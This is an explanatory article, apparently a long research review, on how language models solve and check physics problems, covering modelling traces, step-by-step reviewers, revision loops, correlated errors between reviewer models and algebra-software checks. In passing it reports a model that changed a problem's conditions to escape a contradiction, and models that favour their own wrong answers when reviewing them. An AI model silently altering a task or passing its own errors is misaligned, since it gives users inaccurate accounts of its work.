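To make training examples, a stronger model, Qwen3.5-Flash, generated up to five candidate traces per problem, using the reference solution as a guide. A second model discarded traces that were vague, contradictory or at odds with the diagram. A third model then tried to solve each problem by following the trace, and the researchers kept only traces that led to the right answer. This produced 8,880 examples with diagrams, on top of 12,000 text-only problems. After training the models on these, the researchers used reinforcement learning with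 rewards for the answer and the format, plus a judge's score on 8 to 12 criteria specific to the problem. Human annotators checked 498 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 88% of them.

The gains were smaller than RLAWM's. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, the method raised the PhysReason score of Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 17.3% to 22.9% and that of the 7B version from 28.7% to 32.1%. It lowered the score of the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, the strongest model, from 54.0% to 53.3%, but slightly improved its score when the model had five tries per problem.

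Before any training, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 51.8% on PhysReason in this study. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it scored 30.0% before training and 47.9% after RLAWM. The scores are not comparable because Zhang and colleagues used different test problems and counted each sub-question separately. But the gap suggests that the choice of questions and the marking method can affect a score as much as training does.

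In an ablation on the 7B model, leaving out the worked examples lowered the average score across five collections by 3.7 points, while leaving out the criteria lowered it by 1.3. Because a stronger model wrote the examples, the 7B model may have gained simply by imitating better physics. The study doesn't include a comparison with ordinary solutions by the same stronger model, which would have helped to separate the effect of imitation from any other benefit of the examples.

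The most direct evidence that the setup matters comes from an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues kept the solver fixed and changed only the trace. Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved 72 of 400 problems with no trace, 80 with its own trace and 154 with one from Qwen3.5-Flash. The Qwen3.5-Flash traces more than doubled the score, but traces also include the equations, so part of the solving was already done. The gain of only eight problems from the model's own traces is discouraging for LOCA's interpretation module, which relies on a reading like the solver's own. However, LOCA used far stronger models than a 7B one.

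### What evidence of drift remains

Part of Yang and colleagues' evidence for modelling drift comes from *CMT-Benchmark* (Pan, Berg and colleagues, 2025), a set of 50 research-level problems about condensed matter, the physics of large numbers of interacting particles. The best of the 17 AI models tested, GPT-5, solved 30% of them. The AI models often defaulted to textbook patterns. One problem used a model of a magnet that has no symmetry to break, unlike the textbook version, but some AI models still predicted a symmetry-breaking transition. Another asked why a simulation was inefficient. The AI models often gave the sign problem, a well-known obstacle, as the cause, and some found the real cause only when the question stated that there was no sign problem.

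These mistakes look like drift, but the collection can't show how common drift is, because the problem writers tried their drafts on several models and revised them to make the models fail. Later, Ansari and colleagues also found faults in 30 of the 50 questions or their reference solutions, and attributed only two errors to GPT-5.6 Sol. If a question leaves out a condition, the solver has to supply one, and a reasonable choice can then look like an invented assumption. The audit tested a much newer model than Pan and colleagues did, so it doesn't rule out drift in the 2025 models, but it does mean that low scores on the original questions are weak evidence of drift.

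RLAWM's results don't settle the matter either, because they measure correct answers, not how often a model drifted from the setup before or after training. The solving reward could also have helped by giving the model more feedback to learn from, which might improve it even if drift was never its main weakness. When all eight attempts at a problem get the same reward, the model learns nothing from comparing them. This happened for 29.9% of the groups of attempts when only the answer counted, and for 9.3% once the checker's tests counted too.

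The model's change to the problem to escape a contradiction is the most striking part of the ball example, but it has the least support. Yang and colleagues call the example representative but give no count of similar cases. Zhang and colleagues describe an untrained Qwen3-VL-8B that also got a negative squared speed, while calculating the speed of two buckets hanging from a pulley. It identified the result as impossible, but instead of changing the problem, it found the wrong sign in its energy equation and reached the correct 4.43 m/s.

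Such rechecking nearly disappeared after the model was trained on the modelling traces. Words such as "wait" or "verify" appeared in 309 of 500 responses before this training and in 5 of 500 afterwards. Zhang and colleagues think the trained model more often gets the setup right at first and has less to correct. If so, that saves effort, but a model that seldom rechecks its work may also be less likely to recover from a wrong setup.

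The signs of drift are clearer in the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol kept getting wrong after Ansari and colleagues had repaired or removed the faulty ones. One question required the model to consider parameters that could be complex. In one attempt, it explicitly assumed that they were real, which removed terms that could change the sign of the result. Another question, about light from a sodium lamp passing through two slits, explicitly ruled out one wavelength. All four attempts used that wavelength anyway, though their expressions were otherwise equivalent to the reference solution. Comparing the wavelength with the question would have exposed this mistake, but checking the algebra would not.

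## Reviewing the steps one at a time

After LOCA rewrites a solution as principles and derivations, two reviewers examine each step. The principle reviewer checks whether the stated law, identity or condition is correct and applies in this context. The derivation reviewer checks whether the derivation follows from that principle and from what the solution has already established.

Both the principles and the derivations need checking. *PRISM-Physics* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) classified the first mistake in solutions by six models. The most common kinds were wrong conditions or assumptions, errors in derivation or calculation, and misunderstandings of the physical process.

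### The verdict and the feedback

Jian and colleagues combine the two judgements as

R = R_P ∧ R_D

where R_P and R_D are the judgements of the principle and derivation reviewers and ∧ means "and". A step passes only if both accept it. In the olympiad version, the review of step j takes the step and its context, Cⱼ₋₁, and returns a verdict vⱼ and a written comment fⱼ, which is empty if the step passes:

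(vⱼ, fⱼ) = R(Pⱼ, Dⱼ | Cⱼ₋₁) for j = 1, …, m

The solution passes only if every step does:

V = v₁ ∧ v₂ ∧ … ∧ vₘ

The feedback F is the set of comments on the steps that failed. The system summarises F and passes the summary to the model that rewrites the solution for the next round.

The cleaning version has the same two reviewers but uses holistic review, in which each reviewer reads the whole solution and gives one verdict. The reviewers are told to consider individual steps, but nothing ensures that they do. In the olympiad version, a program requests a verdict on each step in turn, so a reviewer can't skip one.

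### Taking the earlier steps as correct

Reviewers are told to assume that everything before the current step is right. Suppose step 2 of the block solution wrongly uses N = mg = 19.6 N. The friction then comes out as 3.9 N instead of 3.4 N, and the final speed as 5.4 m/s instead of 5.7 m/s. Every number from step 2 onwards is wrong, but the solution contains only one mistake. Reviewers who take step 2 as given should pass steps 3 to 6, because μN is 3.9 N if N is 19.6 N. The feedback then points only to the step that needs repair. If the solution also lost the ½ in step 6, the same round of review could catch that too.

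A reviewer could instead stop at the first error, as one of the grading prompts in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) requires. That is enough to reject a proof, but it is a slow way to repair a long solution, because first errors tend to come early and the reviewer would leave most of the derivation unread. In *PhysElite*, Claude Opus 4.6 made its first error at step 2.48 on average, and weaker open models made theirs near step 1.4.

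Jian and colleagues run the reviews in order, but the formula doesn't require it. The verdict on step 7 depends on the text of steps 1 to 6, not on the verdicts for those steps, so all the reviews in a round could run in parallel.

But a step can pass review even though its result is false, if it follows correctly from a faulty earlier step. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) calls this an accumulation error. Its method records which earlier steps each step uses, and a program then follows these links to find the sound steps that inherit a mistake. With GPT-4o as the reviewer, the method correctly labelled 45% of accumulation errors in incorrect solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 13% when GPT-4o read the solution so far and had to identify them itself. LOCA does not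 label inherited errors, so a pass on step 5 means only that step 5 is right if steps 1 to 4 are.

### From valid steps to a valid answer

Conditional verdicts are still enough to establish the answer if every step passes and the reviewers are right. Call a step valid if its principle and derivation are true whenever everything in its context is true. Suppose the physical setup, C₀, is true of the situation in the problem and every step is valid.

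Step 1 relies only on C₀, so P₁ and D₁ are true. Adding them to C₀ gives C₁, which therefore contains only true statements. The same argument works at every later step. If everything in Cⱼ₋₁ is true, then Pⱼ and Dⱼ are true, and so is everything in Cⱼ. By induction, everything in Cₘ is true, including the answer.

The argument makes several assumptions:

- **The setup is correct.** After modelling drift, valid steps give the answer to a different problem.
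- **The reviewers are correct.** The induction concerns valid steps, but V records only that the reviewers accepted them.
- **No step relies on a later result.** Otherwise two false statements could support each other.
- **Statements and symbols keep their meaning.** The asteroid solution broke this rule when it treated an outward vector as if it pointed inwards.
- **The statements are exact.** Approximations can add up. Ten steps that each inflate a result by 5% make it 63% too large.
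- **The last result answers the question.**

Reviewers' verdicts become harder to trust as solutions get longer. Suppose two reviewers check each step, and each wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, independently of the other and of earlier steps. A sound 20-step solution then has to pass 40 judgements, and its chance of passing all of them is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. Yeadon and colleagues give the same warning about one of their own tests, in which reviewers saw one step at a time and any objection counted against the whole solution. Missed errors are just as serious, because a solution with one wrong step passes if the reviewers miss that step.

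### One plasma step, two reviews

Jian and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two kinds of review with the plasma problem, in which a step wrongly dropped the ions' inertia. The step started from the equation of motion

mₙ(v·∇)v = en(E + v × B)

with mₙ standing for the ions' mass per unit volume, n for their number per unit volume, e for their charge and v for their velocity. E and B are the electric and magnetic fields. The left side is the inertial term. The step assumed that it was small, set the right side to roughly zero and concluded that E ≈ vB.

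The step-by-step reviewer rejected the neglect of inertia, which is reasonable only if the plasma changes much more slowly than the ions circle around the magnetic field. In a field of 1 tesla, a proton circles about 15 million times a second (15 MHz). The frequency in the problem was 1 GHz, more than 60 times higher, so the inertial term could not be ignored.

Given the same solution, the holistic reviewer called the assumption "a standard approximation in magnetized plasma physics" and passed the step. That description is accurate, but the reviewer did not check the approximation against the numbers in the problem.

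The developers selected this one case to show the advantage of their method. They do not count how often each kind of review caught an error that the other missed, and a second run of either reviewer might have gone differently. They say the length of the solution kept the holistic reviewer from examining each step closely. That is plausible, but by the last step, a step-by-step reviewer's context also contains almost the whole solution. For a 20-step solution, it has to read 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 steps in all, compared with 20 in a holistic review. Perhaps being asked about only one step at a time matters more than the amount of text.

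Step-by-step review also missed a simple numerical error. In the asteroid problem, step 23 had to evaluate 4σT³, where σ is a physical constant and T is a temperature of 177.5 K. The solution gave 1,266 instead of about 1.27. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model behind this run, usually got this calculation right when given it alone. But when Jian and colleagues asked it to check all the calculations in step 23, it obtained 1,269.1 and reported a minor discrepancy that did not affect the conclusion. The solution had concluded that iron asteroids feel a stronger push from their own heat radiation than stony ones, but with the correct value, its own formula gives a push about 13 times larger for stony ones. Step 23 was far from atomic, with at least six calculations, and a reviewer checking only one of them might have done better.

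Research on mathematical proofs gives some further support for checking one step at a time. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) compared whole-proof checking with strict step-level checking on a selected set of 21 proofs, 10 of them explicitly invalid. Whole-proof checking caught 8 of the 10, and step-level checking caught all of them. The difference is only two proofs, and it may not be due entirely to the division into steps, because the step-level checker also traced the outside results that each step relied on.

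Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, ran a larger test in which a language model rewrote proofs as modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The model then checked every module, assuming that the results it used were correct. One proof had established that a set cannot contain both d and −d. A later module took this to mean that all the nonzero members of the set had the same sign, which is a much stronger claim, and the checker rejected the module.

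On 200 competition proofs written by AI models, the modular method and a direct reading of the whole proof both found around 90% of the wrong steps, but the modular method raised fewer false alarms. On 100 research papers with known errors, it also found more of the errors than the direct reading did. Dividing the argument seemed to help more when it was longer. The modular method also rewrites the proof and uses a final model to weigh the objections, so the comparison tests the whole procedure, not just the effect of asking each reviewer a narrower question.

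### How much should the reviewer see?

LOCA shows the reviewer everything that came before the step. Other methods show only the statements the step uses, on the theory that irrelevant text distracts the model. In *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write solutions as numbered statements, with each step citing the statements it relied on. They then had the same model review 50 valid and 50 flawed solutions from each of six collections of mathematics and reasoning problems.

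| What the reviewer saw | Valid solutions passed | Flawed solutions caught | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole solution at once | 97% | 7% | 52% |
| One step and everything before it | 66% | 48% | 57% |
| One step and only the statements it cited | 85% | 54% | 69% |

Reviewing one step at a time made GPT-3.5 much more critical of valid solutions as well as flawed ones. Most of the gain in average accuracy came from removing uncited statements. The whole solutions were in ordinary prose, so the first row also differs in format. There was no gain on a task in which every step depended on all the earlier ones.

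Mukherjee and colleagues applied the same idea to ordinary solutions by having a model work out afterwards which earlier steps each step needed. On competition mathematics, GPT-4o's accuracy at labelling steps rose from 66.5% to 76.5% when it saw only the needed earlier steps. But on solutions with correct final answers, its accuracy fell from 98.6% to 91.8% because it flagged sound steps more often. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, fell from 90.6% to 51.0% on those solutions and did worse overall. These models are old, and newer ones may be harder to distract with irrelevant steps.

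It may be safe to leave out earlier working when giving a reviewer a step to check, but not the problem statement. A solver who misapplies a law has often overlooked the fact that rules it out, and is therefore unlikely to cite it. The plasma step cited force balance and negligible pressure but not the 1 GHz frequency, so a reviewer who saw only what the step cited would have had no grounds for rejecting the approximation.

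Barkallah and colleagues partly address this by giving their checker the premises of each result that a module uses and requiring the module to show that those premises hold before using the result. A comparable rule for LOCA would require every boxed law to come with its conditions, and every derivation to show that the problem meets them.

### Scoring steps against a reference solution

Reviewing becomes much easier when a correct worked solution is available. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *PhysReason*, use one to score the working in their collection of exam and competition problems. For each step of the reference, a language model finds the corresponding passage in the solution under test. The passage earns half a mark for the formula and half for the value:

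step score = 0.5 × formula score + 0.5 × value score

The solution's score is the average over all the steps, and the earliest passage with less than full marks counts as the first error.

This rule would give the block solution with N = mg full marks for step 1 and none for step 2. Steps 3 to 6 would each get half a mark for the right formula with the wrong value, for a total of 3 out of 6. The solution would lose half its marks for a single mistake because the rule also penalises the errors that follow from it.

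To test the method, Zhang and colleagues had people mark the first error in a sample of 1,000 solutions. The structured comparison found that step 97% to 98% of the time. Four models that received the same reference solution and were asked just to name the first wrong step were right 33% to 38% of the time. Breaking the comparison into small tasks clearly helped, but the tasks were to match passages and formulas to a known solution, which is easier than judging an argument without one.

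PRISM-Physics also uses reference solutions but arranges their formulas in a graph, with arrows from each formula to those derived from it. A program decides whether two formulas are equivalent by choosing random values for all but one of the variables, solving for the remaining one and comparing the results. If M is the set of reference formulas that appear in the solution, Anc(M) is the set of formulas that lead to them, and 𝓕 is the set of all formulas in the reference, the score is

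S = |M ∪ Anc(M)| / |𝓕|

In the block problem, a solution that matched only the friction formula would get credit for that formula and for the normal force it depends on, or 2 out of 6. It would get no credit for the height of the incline, which comes earlier in the table but isn't used to find the friction.

Every formula in the graph has to lead to a final answer. If the problem has only one, a solution that matches it gets full marks under this rule, whatever else the solution contains. The score therefore can't reveal a false argument that reaches the right answer, as in the violin solution.

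Zhao and colleagues compared each method's scores with experts' marks for 70 solutions by DeepSeek-V3. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Their method reached 0.346, compared with 0.294 for a language model judging right or wrong and 0.213 for their reimplementation of PhysReason's step scoring. All three correlations are weak. PhysReason's method can do poorly here despite its success at locating first errors, because it can find the first error and still deduct too many marks for the steps that follow.

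The formula matching can also mark correct answers wrong. Ansari and colleagues audited 74 PRISM-Physics questions on which the program had marked every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol wrong. They blamed the grading for 48 of these failures, the question or reference solution for 26, and the model for none. The audit covered only final answers, but the step scores rely on the same kind of matching.

### How often models find the wrong step

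Without a reference solution, locating an error is much harder than noticing that a solution has one. The eight reviewers in Yeadon and colleagues' study identified the first wrong step in only 26% of the flawed physics solutions. They objected to an earlier step in 15% and a later step in 21%, and found no error in the remaining 38%.

Accepting objections that were one step away from the error raised the success rate by 11 percentage points, less than the 14 points that random placement would have gained, so there is little sign that these objections were near misses. The correct location is also sometimes debatable. When the human annotators and a debate between two AI models both identified a wrong step, they chose the same one 51% of the time. The reviewers did better, but still poorly, on the 19 solutions where the annotators, the debate and the final label all agreed, finding the wrong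 step 38% of the time.

Knowing the final answer raised the rate at which reviewers found the error's exact location from 26% to 38%, but it also raised the share of objections that came after the true error from 21% to 35%. The reviewers may have worked backwards from the wrong answer and stopped too soon.

Tests that use planted mistakes probably overstate reviewers' accuracy. Mukherjee and colleagues had GPT-4o insert errors into correct solutions and adjust the later steps to match. GPT-4o then reviewed solutions to competition mathematics problems with the full context. It labelled 68% of the steps correctly in the altered solutions, but only 51% in solutions that a model had got wrong by itself.

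None of these physics measurements used LOCA's format with its two reviewers, but they suggest that a comment on a step is not reliable evidence that the error is there.

### Errors that are not in any step

Even a perfect step reviewer can miss something that the solution leaves out. The global verdict V covers only the steps present, so an empty solution would pass. Deleting a disputed step can also turn a rejection into a pass if no later step obviously needs it.

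A forgotten force is easy to catch if a step states the net force, as in the apple solution. But if the restated problem omits the force, reviewers who trust the restatement may find every later step consistent with it. Ling and colleagues describe a similar failure in a question about a girl with 10 quarters and 17 pennies. GPT-3.5 took "pennies" to mean a sum of money instead of a type of coin and converted the quarters. The step-by-step check did not detect the misreading.

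A missed case can be harder to notice because every step in the solution may be correct. Suppose the question is how hard one can push a block up a rough incline without moving it. A solution with friction acting up the slope gives the smallest push that stops the block from sliding down. Each step is valid for that case, but the question asks for the largest push, which requires a second calculation with friction acting down the slope.

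Discarded roots cause similar trouble. If someone throws a ball upwards at 20 m/s and g is 10 m/s², the ball is 15 m up after 1 second and again after 3 seconds. A solution might give only t = 1 s. A strict reviewer of the derivation should object that the equation has two roots, but a reviewer who only substitutes that value back into the equation will find that it works.

Zhang and colleagues give a real example of an omitted condition. A car waits while a line of children crosses a 6 m wide road at 0.5 m/s. A model calculated a crossing time of 12 seconds, which is right for one child. But the line is also 6 m long, so the last child finishes crossing 24 seconds after the first one starts. Comparing the model's solution with the reference solution revealed the omission.

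When there is no reference, a reviewer has to check the whole solution for what is missing. One of the whole-proof grading prompts in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* lists missing cases and proving the wrong statement as grounds for rejection. A physics version could also have the reviewer check whether the solution accounts for every force, stated condition and root. LOCA's olympiad version replaced whole-solution review with step-by-step review, but a solution could go through both, since they target partly different errors.

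## Revising the solution and deciding when to stop

When a reviewer rejects a step, LOCA tries to repair the solution instead of discarding it. The augmenting model uses the summary of the reviewers' comments to write a new version, which the reviewers then check from the beginning. Any single verdict may be wrong, so LOCA doesn't accept or reject a solution based on just one.

### Three passes in a row, five failures in all

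Two counters determine when the loop ends. One counts consecutive rounds in which every step passes and resets to zero after a failure, while the other counts all failed rounds and never resets. For the cleaning version, Fang and colleagues set the loop to accept the solution after three consecutive passes and reject it after five total failures. At most two passes can come before each failure, so a run lasts 3 to 15 rounds. The cleaning version also requires the final answer to match the original one. The olympiad version uses the same two counters.

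Suppose a solution has 25 steps, all correct, and the reviewers wrongly object to each step 2% of the time. The chance that a whole round passes is 0.98²⁵, or about 60%.

Now suppose that the solution never changes and passes each round with probability p, independently of the other rounds. Whenever the count of passes is at zero, the solution starts a new attempt at three passes in a row. The attempt succeeds with probability p³ and otherwise ends in a failure. The fifth failure ends the loop, so the solution gets five attempts. The chance that one of them succeeds is

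1 − (1 − p³)⁵

| Chance of passing one round | Chance of three passes at the first attempt | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 22% | 70% |
| 50% | 13% | 49% |
| 20% | 0.8% | 4% |

LOCA's rule accepts only 4% of flawed solutions that pass 20% of their rounds, whereas a single review would accept 20% of them. The rule also rejects 30% of sound solutions that pass 60% of their rounds, and would reject 78% without the allowance for failures. Losing some sound solutions is tolerable for someone cleaning a large collection, but less so for someone who needs an answer to one problem.

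The arithmetic is also a reason not to split solutions too finely. If the same solution had 50 steps and the reviewers still objected to 2% of them, it would pass 36% of its rounds and LOCA would accept it only 22% of the time. Smaller steps may attract fewer false alarms, but the rate per step would have to fall by about half to keep the acceptance rate the same.

### The same mistake every time

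Real rounds are not independent, because the text changes after a failure, which changes its chance of passing. A good revision raises that chance, but a revision in response to a false alarm can damage a sound solution. The cleaning version's prompt requires the augmenting model to fix all the reported errors and does not invite it to dispute any of them.

Reviewers also tend to repeat their mistakes. Suppose that flawed solutions pass 20% of rounds on average. If every flawed solution has a 20% chance of passing each round, LOCA accepts 4% of them. If instead the reviewer always misses the errors in one flawed solution in five and always catches the errors in the rest, the average is still 20%, but LOCA accepts 20% of the flawed solutions. Extra rounds of review would not lower that figure.

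There is some evidence for such blind spots. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, three ordinary proof-checking methods repeatedly accepted the same invalid proof over three trials. False alarms can have lasting causes too. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a reviewer rejecting a valid argument because it used a standard approximation without showing the routine steps. Another reviewer expected a definition using open intervals and rejected an equivalent one using closed intervals. Rereading would probably not change such verdicts, but revision might, because the augmenting model can add the routine steps or explain the equivalence.

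### How a revision lost a minus sign

The two errors that remained in LOCA's best olympiad run were both in the asteroid problem, which concerns the Yarkovsky effect, a weak force that slowly changes a rotating asteroid's orbit. The surface takes time to warm up and cool down, so its hottest part does not face the Sun directly, and the heat it radiates pushes the asteroid partly sideways.

The first error was the wrong direction of the force on the surface, and a revision introduced it. An earlier version of the solution had the formula

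F = −(J/c)**n**

Here J again measures the heat radiated and **n** points outwards, so the minus sign is correct. The size is wrong because the radiation leaves at many angles, and radiation leaving at a slant pushes less directly. After a reviewer objected that the solution had not justified the formula, the augmenting model accounted for the angles and correctly added a factor of 2/3. Jian and colleagues found that it had also dropped the minus sign, but the reviewers passed the new formula.

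Comparing the two versions would have shown that the sign had changed for no stated reason, but LOCA gives its reviewers only the current version.

The second error was numerical. To compare stony and iron asteroids of the same size, the solution calculated a factor proportional to the strength of the effect:

S = X / (ρ[(X + Y)² + X²])

Here ρ is the asteroid's density, X depends on how well it conducts and stores heat, and Y = 4σT³ measures how much more heat its surface radiates for each degree of warming. Replacing the solution's value for Y, 1,266, with the correct 1.27 reverses the result:

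| | Stony | Iron |
|---|---|---|
| ρ (kg/m³) | 3,500 | 8,000 |
| X (W/m²K) | 82.9 | 494.3 |
| S with Y = 1,266 | 1.30 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.85 × 10⁻⁸ |
| S with Y = 1.27 | 1.70 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.26 × 10⁻⁷ |

The mistake changed how S varies with X as well as the scale of the numbers. When Y is much larger than X, S increases with X, which favours iron, but when Y is much smaller than X, S is close to 1/(2ρX) and decreases with X. The decrease makes physical sense because iron conducts heat well, which evens out the temperature differences that cause the effect.

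When Gemini 2.5 Pro later rechecked the whole step, it cubed the temperature almost correctly but then made an error of the same factor of 1,000. It repeated the comparison with its own value and confirmed the wrong conclusion. Jian and colleagues blame a mathematical defect in the model. But Gemini can usually do this calculation in isolation, so seeing the wrong figure may have influenced its result, which would not happen with a calculator.

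### Can a model repair its own work?

*Contextual Drag* (2026) describes a similar effect, in which errors in an earlier attempt bias the next one. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, became steadily less accurate as it revised its own solutions. When the researchers instead had it solve each problem several times from scratch and took the most common answer, its accuracy rose with the number of attempts. The model was among the most strongly affected, so its decline is not typical.

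Early results for self-correction in mathematics were poor. Self-Refine, a 2023 method, has one model criticise and rewrite its own output. It produced large gains on tasks such as writing dialogue, but in mathematics it raised GPT-4's score only from 92.9% to 93.1% and left GPT-3.5's at 64.1%, according to results reprinted in *Beyond Output Critique* (2026).

Models can also detect errors that they fail to correct. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), which tested older models, GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but corrected only 26.8%. This fell to 15.5% when the researchers also gave it its own guess about where the error was. That is worrying for LOCA, whose feedback is a model's opinion of which steps are wrong. But LOCA's feedback also explains each error and comes from much stronger models.

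In the same study, the most accurate model, from DeepSeek, corrected the smallest share of its errors, 16.7%. That model was right 94% of the time, so it had few errors to correct, and those were probably the hardest.

Part of the difficulty may be that models are worse at correcting errors in their own work. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error either in the model's own reply or in the user's message. Across 14 models not specially trained for long reasoning, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error closed most of the gap, so the models could often correct the error but did not do so unprompted.

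LOCA probably avoids some of this by sending the solution to a reviewer in a new request. But Tsui planted the errors in that experiment. When he collected mistakes that models had actually made and failed to correct, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The models could often correct the planted errors, but a real error may reflect something the model does not know.

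The best evidence for a loop like LOCA's comes from mathematics. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) had a model write a proof, improve it once, and then go through repeated rounds of review and correction. They accepted a proof only after it passed five reviews. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, the loop solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

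Five passes in a row is a stricter requirement than LOCA's three. A solution that passes 60% of its rounds would pass five in a row only 8% of the time. Huang and Yang reduce the effect of false alarms in other ways. Their reviewer separates critical errors from gaps in the justification, and if it finds a gap, it assumes that step's conclusion is true and checks the rest. The model can then reread the error report and delete objections that it considers mistaken. If the solving model disagrees with an objection, Huang and Yang encourage it to reword the passage to prevent the misunderstanding.

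Huang and Yang say that their reviewer rarely misses a critical error and that running it again usually catches one it missed. They base this impression on long use and give no measurements. If they are right, the misses are mostly random, and repeated review works about as well as expected from the arithmetic.

An independent group, MathArena, had already tested the three models without the loop. Each model wrote 32 solutions per problem and chose the best one, and the scores ranged from 21.4% to 38.1%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Huang and Yang ran their loop as many times as they needed to get a correct solution. MathArena later ran the loop on a competition for university students, where it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 57.7% to 94.5%.

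Some of that gain may come from extra thinking time. Gemini almost always used up its limit of 32,768 reasoning tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) on the first draft, and each further request gave it a new allowance. The loop also failed on the sixth olympiad problem with all three models. Gemini's proof wrongly assumed that every tile in a grid must lie entirely to one side of the uncovered squares, and correcting individual steps can't do much when the main idea is wrong.

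Revising several different solutions instead of one can reduce that risk. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) has a model criticise and repair each of several attempts separately, then takes a majority vote on the answers. It reports that both the variety of attempts and the repairs help. LOCA revises a single solution, so the augmenting model has to detect and replace any bad approach in the draft.

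### A different model as reviewer

In Jian and colleagues' tests, one model wrote, rewrote and reviewed the draft. They note that LOCA could use different models for drafting and reviewing. Huang and Yang also used one model throughout and suggest combining several.

A model is a poor choice to review its own work. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images. All six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models, even after the researchers adjusted for each model's general leniency. Whatever led a model to a wrong answer probably also made that answer look right on review. Deliberate favouritism can't explain the result, because the models weren't told which model had written each answer.

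In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measured the benefit of review across 37 models and nine kinds of task. They defined a reviewer's gain as the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the share of all solutions that are correct. If a solver is right 60% of the time and 75% of the solutions the reviewer accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. Models gained least from reviewing their own solutions and most from reviewers in a different model family. Reviewers whose own solutions were more similar to the solver's accepted more incorrect answers.

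The strongest reasoning models gained almost nothing from reviewing themselves. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions from the Qwen3 models, compared with 1% to 2% for two older families. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training can still improve self-review in small models, but such training does not make the reviewer's errors independent of the solver's.

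Choosing a reviewer from another company doesn't make its errors independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer tend to make the same mistakes, but so do accurate models in general. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always err together. By the paper's formula, the three judges provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

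Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for what this means for a checking system. If two reviewers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is r, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of errors. If their misses were independent, both would miss 4% of errors. With a correlation of 0.56, that rises to 13%. If they always missed the same errors, it would be 20%, and the second reviewer would catch no errors that the first had missed.

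Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgements from their internal activity. By one method, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26 when they paired models from different families instead of the same one, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. By another method, that rate rose slightly. This doesn't contradict Lu and colleagues, because Gorbett and colleagues had both models judge fixed claims that neither had written. The studies give good reason not to let a model review its own solution, but less reason to think that a reviewer from another family will catch what the first model missed.

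A reviewer's accuracy can matter more than its model family. In the example with a correlation of 0.56, halving both reviewers' miss rates to 10% would cut their shared misses from 13% to 6%. Halving the correlation instead would cut them only to about 8%.

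## Checking steps with algebra software, code and formal proof

Algebra software doesn't have a language model's blind spots. It could take over part of the reviewer's work, but somebody first has to translate the step into a form the program can process. In an automated system, the translator is usually another language model, which can also make mistakes. Stronger checks generally need more translation.

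| Check | What to translate | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | The dimensions of each symbol | Both sides are the same kind of quantity | Signs, numerical factors, the choice of law |
| Limiting cases | The result and a special case with a known answer | The result is right in that case | Every other case |
| Numerical recomputation | A formula and its input values | The arithmetic is right for those values | The formula |
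| Symbolic algebra | The equations before and after a step | The second follows from the first | The first equation |
| Proof in Lean | Every object, assumption and conclusion | The conclusion follows from the assumptions | Whether the assumptions describe the problem |

### A lost factor of two

Take the block that slides a distance L down a rough incline. Its kinetic energy at the bottom is K = mgL(sin θ − μ cos θ). Suppose that the last step states the principle K = ½mv² correctly, but its derivation concludes that

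v² = gL(sin θ − μ cos θ)

The right side should be twice as large. This is the slip that earlier gave 4.0 m/s instead of 5.7 m/s.

The formula passes a unit check despite the missing factor of 2, because the 2 has no units. Multiplying g (m/s²) by L (m) gives m²/s², the units of v².

Only some limiting cases catch the error. If μ = tan θ, friction exactly cancels the pull of gravity along the slope, so a block that starts from rest should gain no speed. The formula correctly gives zero, as it would with any factor in front. If θ = 90°, the block falls freely, so v² should be 2gL, but the formula gives gL.

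Numerical checks vary in the same way. Evaluating the faulty formula again returns the same 4.0 m/s, but putting that speed into ½mv² gives 16 J instead of the 32 J the block should have. Recomputing the arithmetic would also have caught the missed factor of a thousand in LOCA's asteroid solution.

SymPy, a free Python library for algebra, can check the step for all values at once. A short script enters the two equations for K, solves them for v² and subtracts the claimed formula. The difference should be zero, but here it simplifies to gL(sin θ − μ cos θ).

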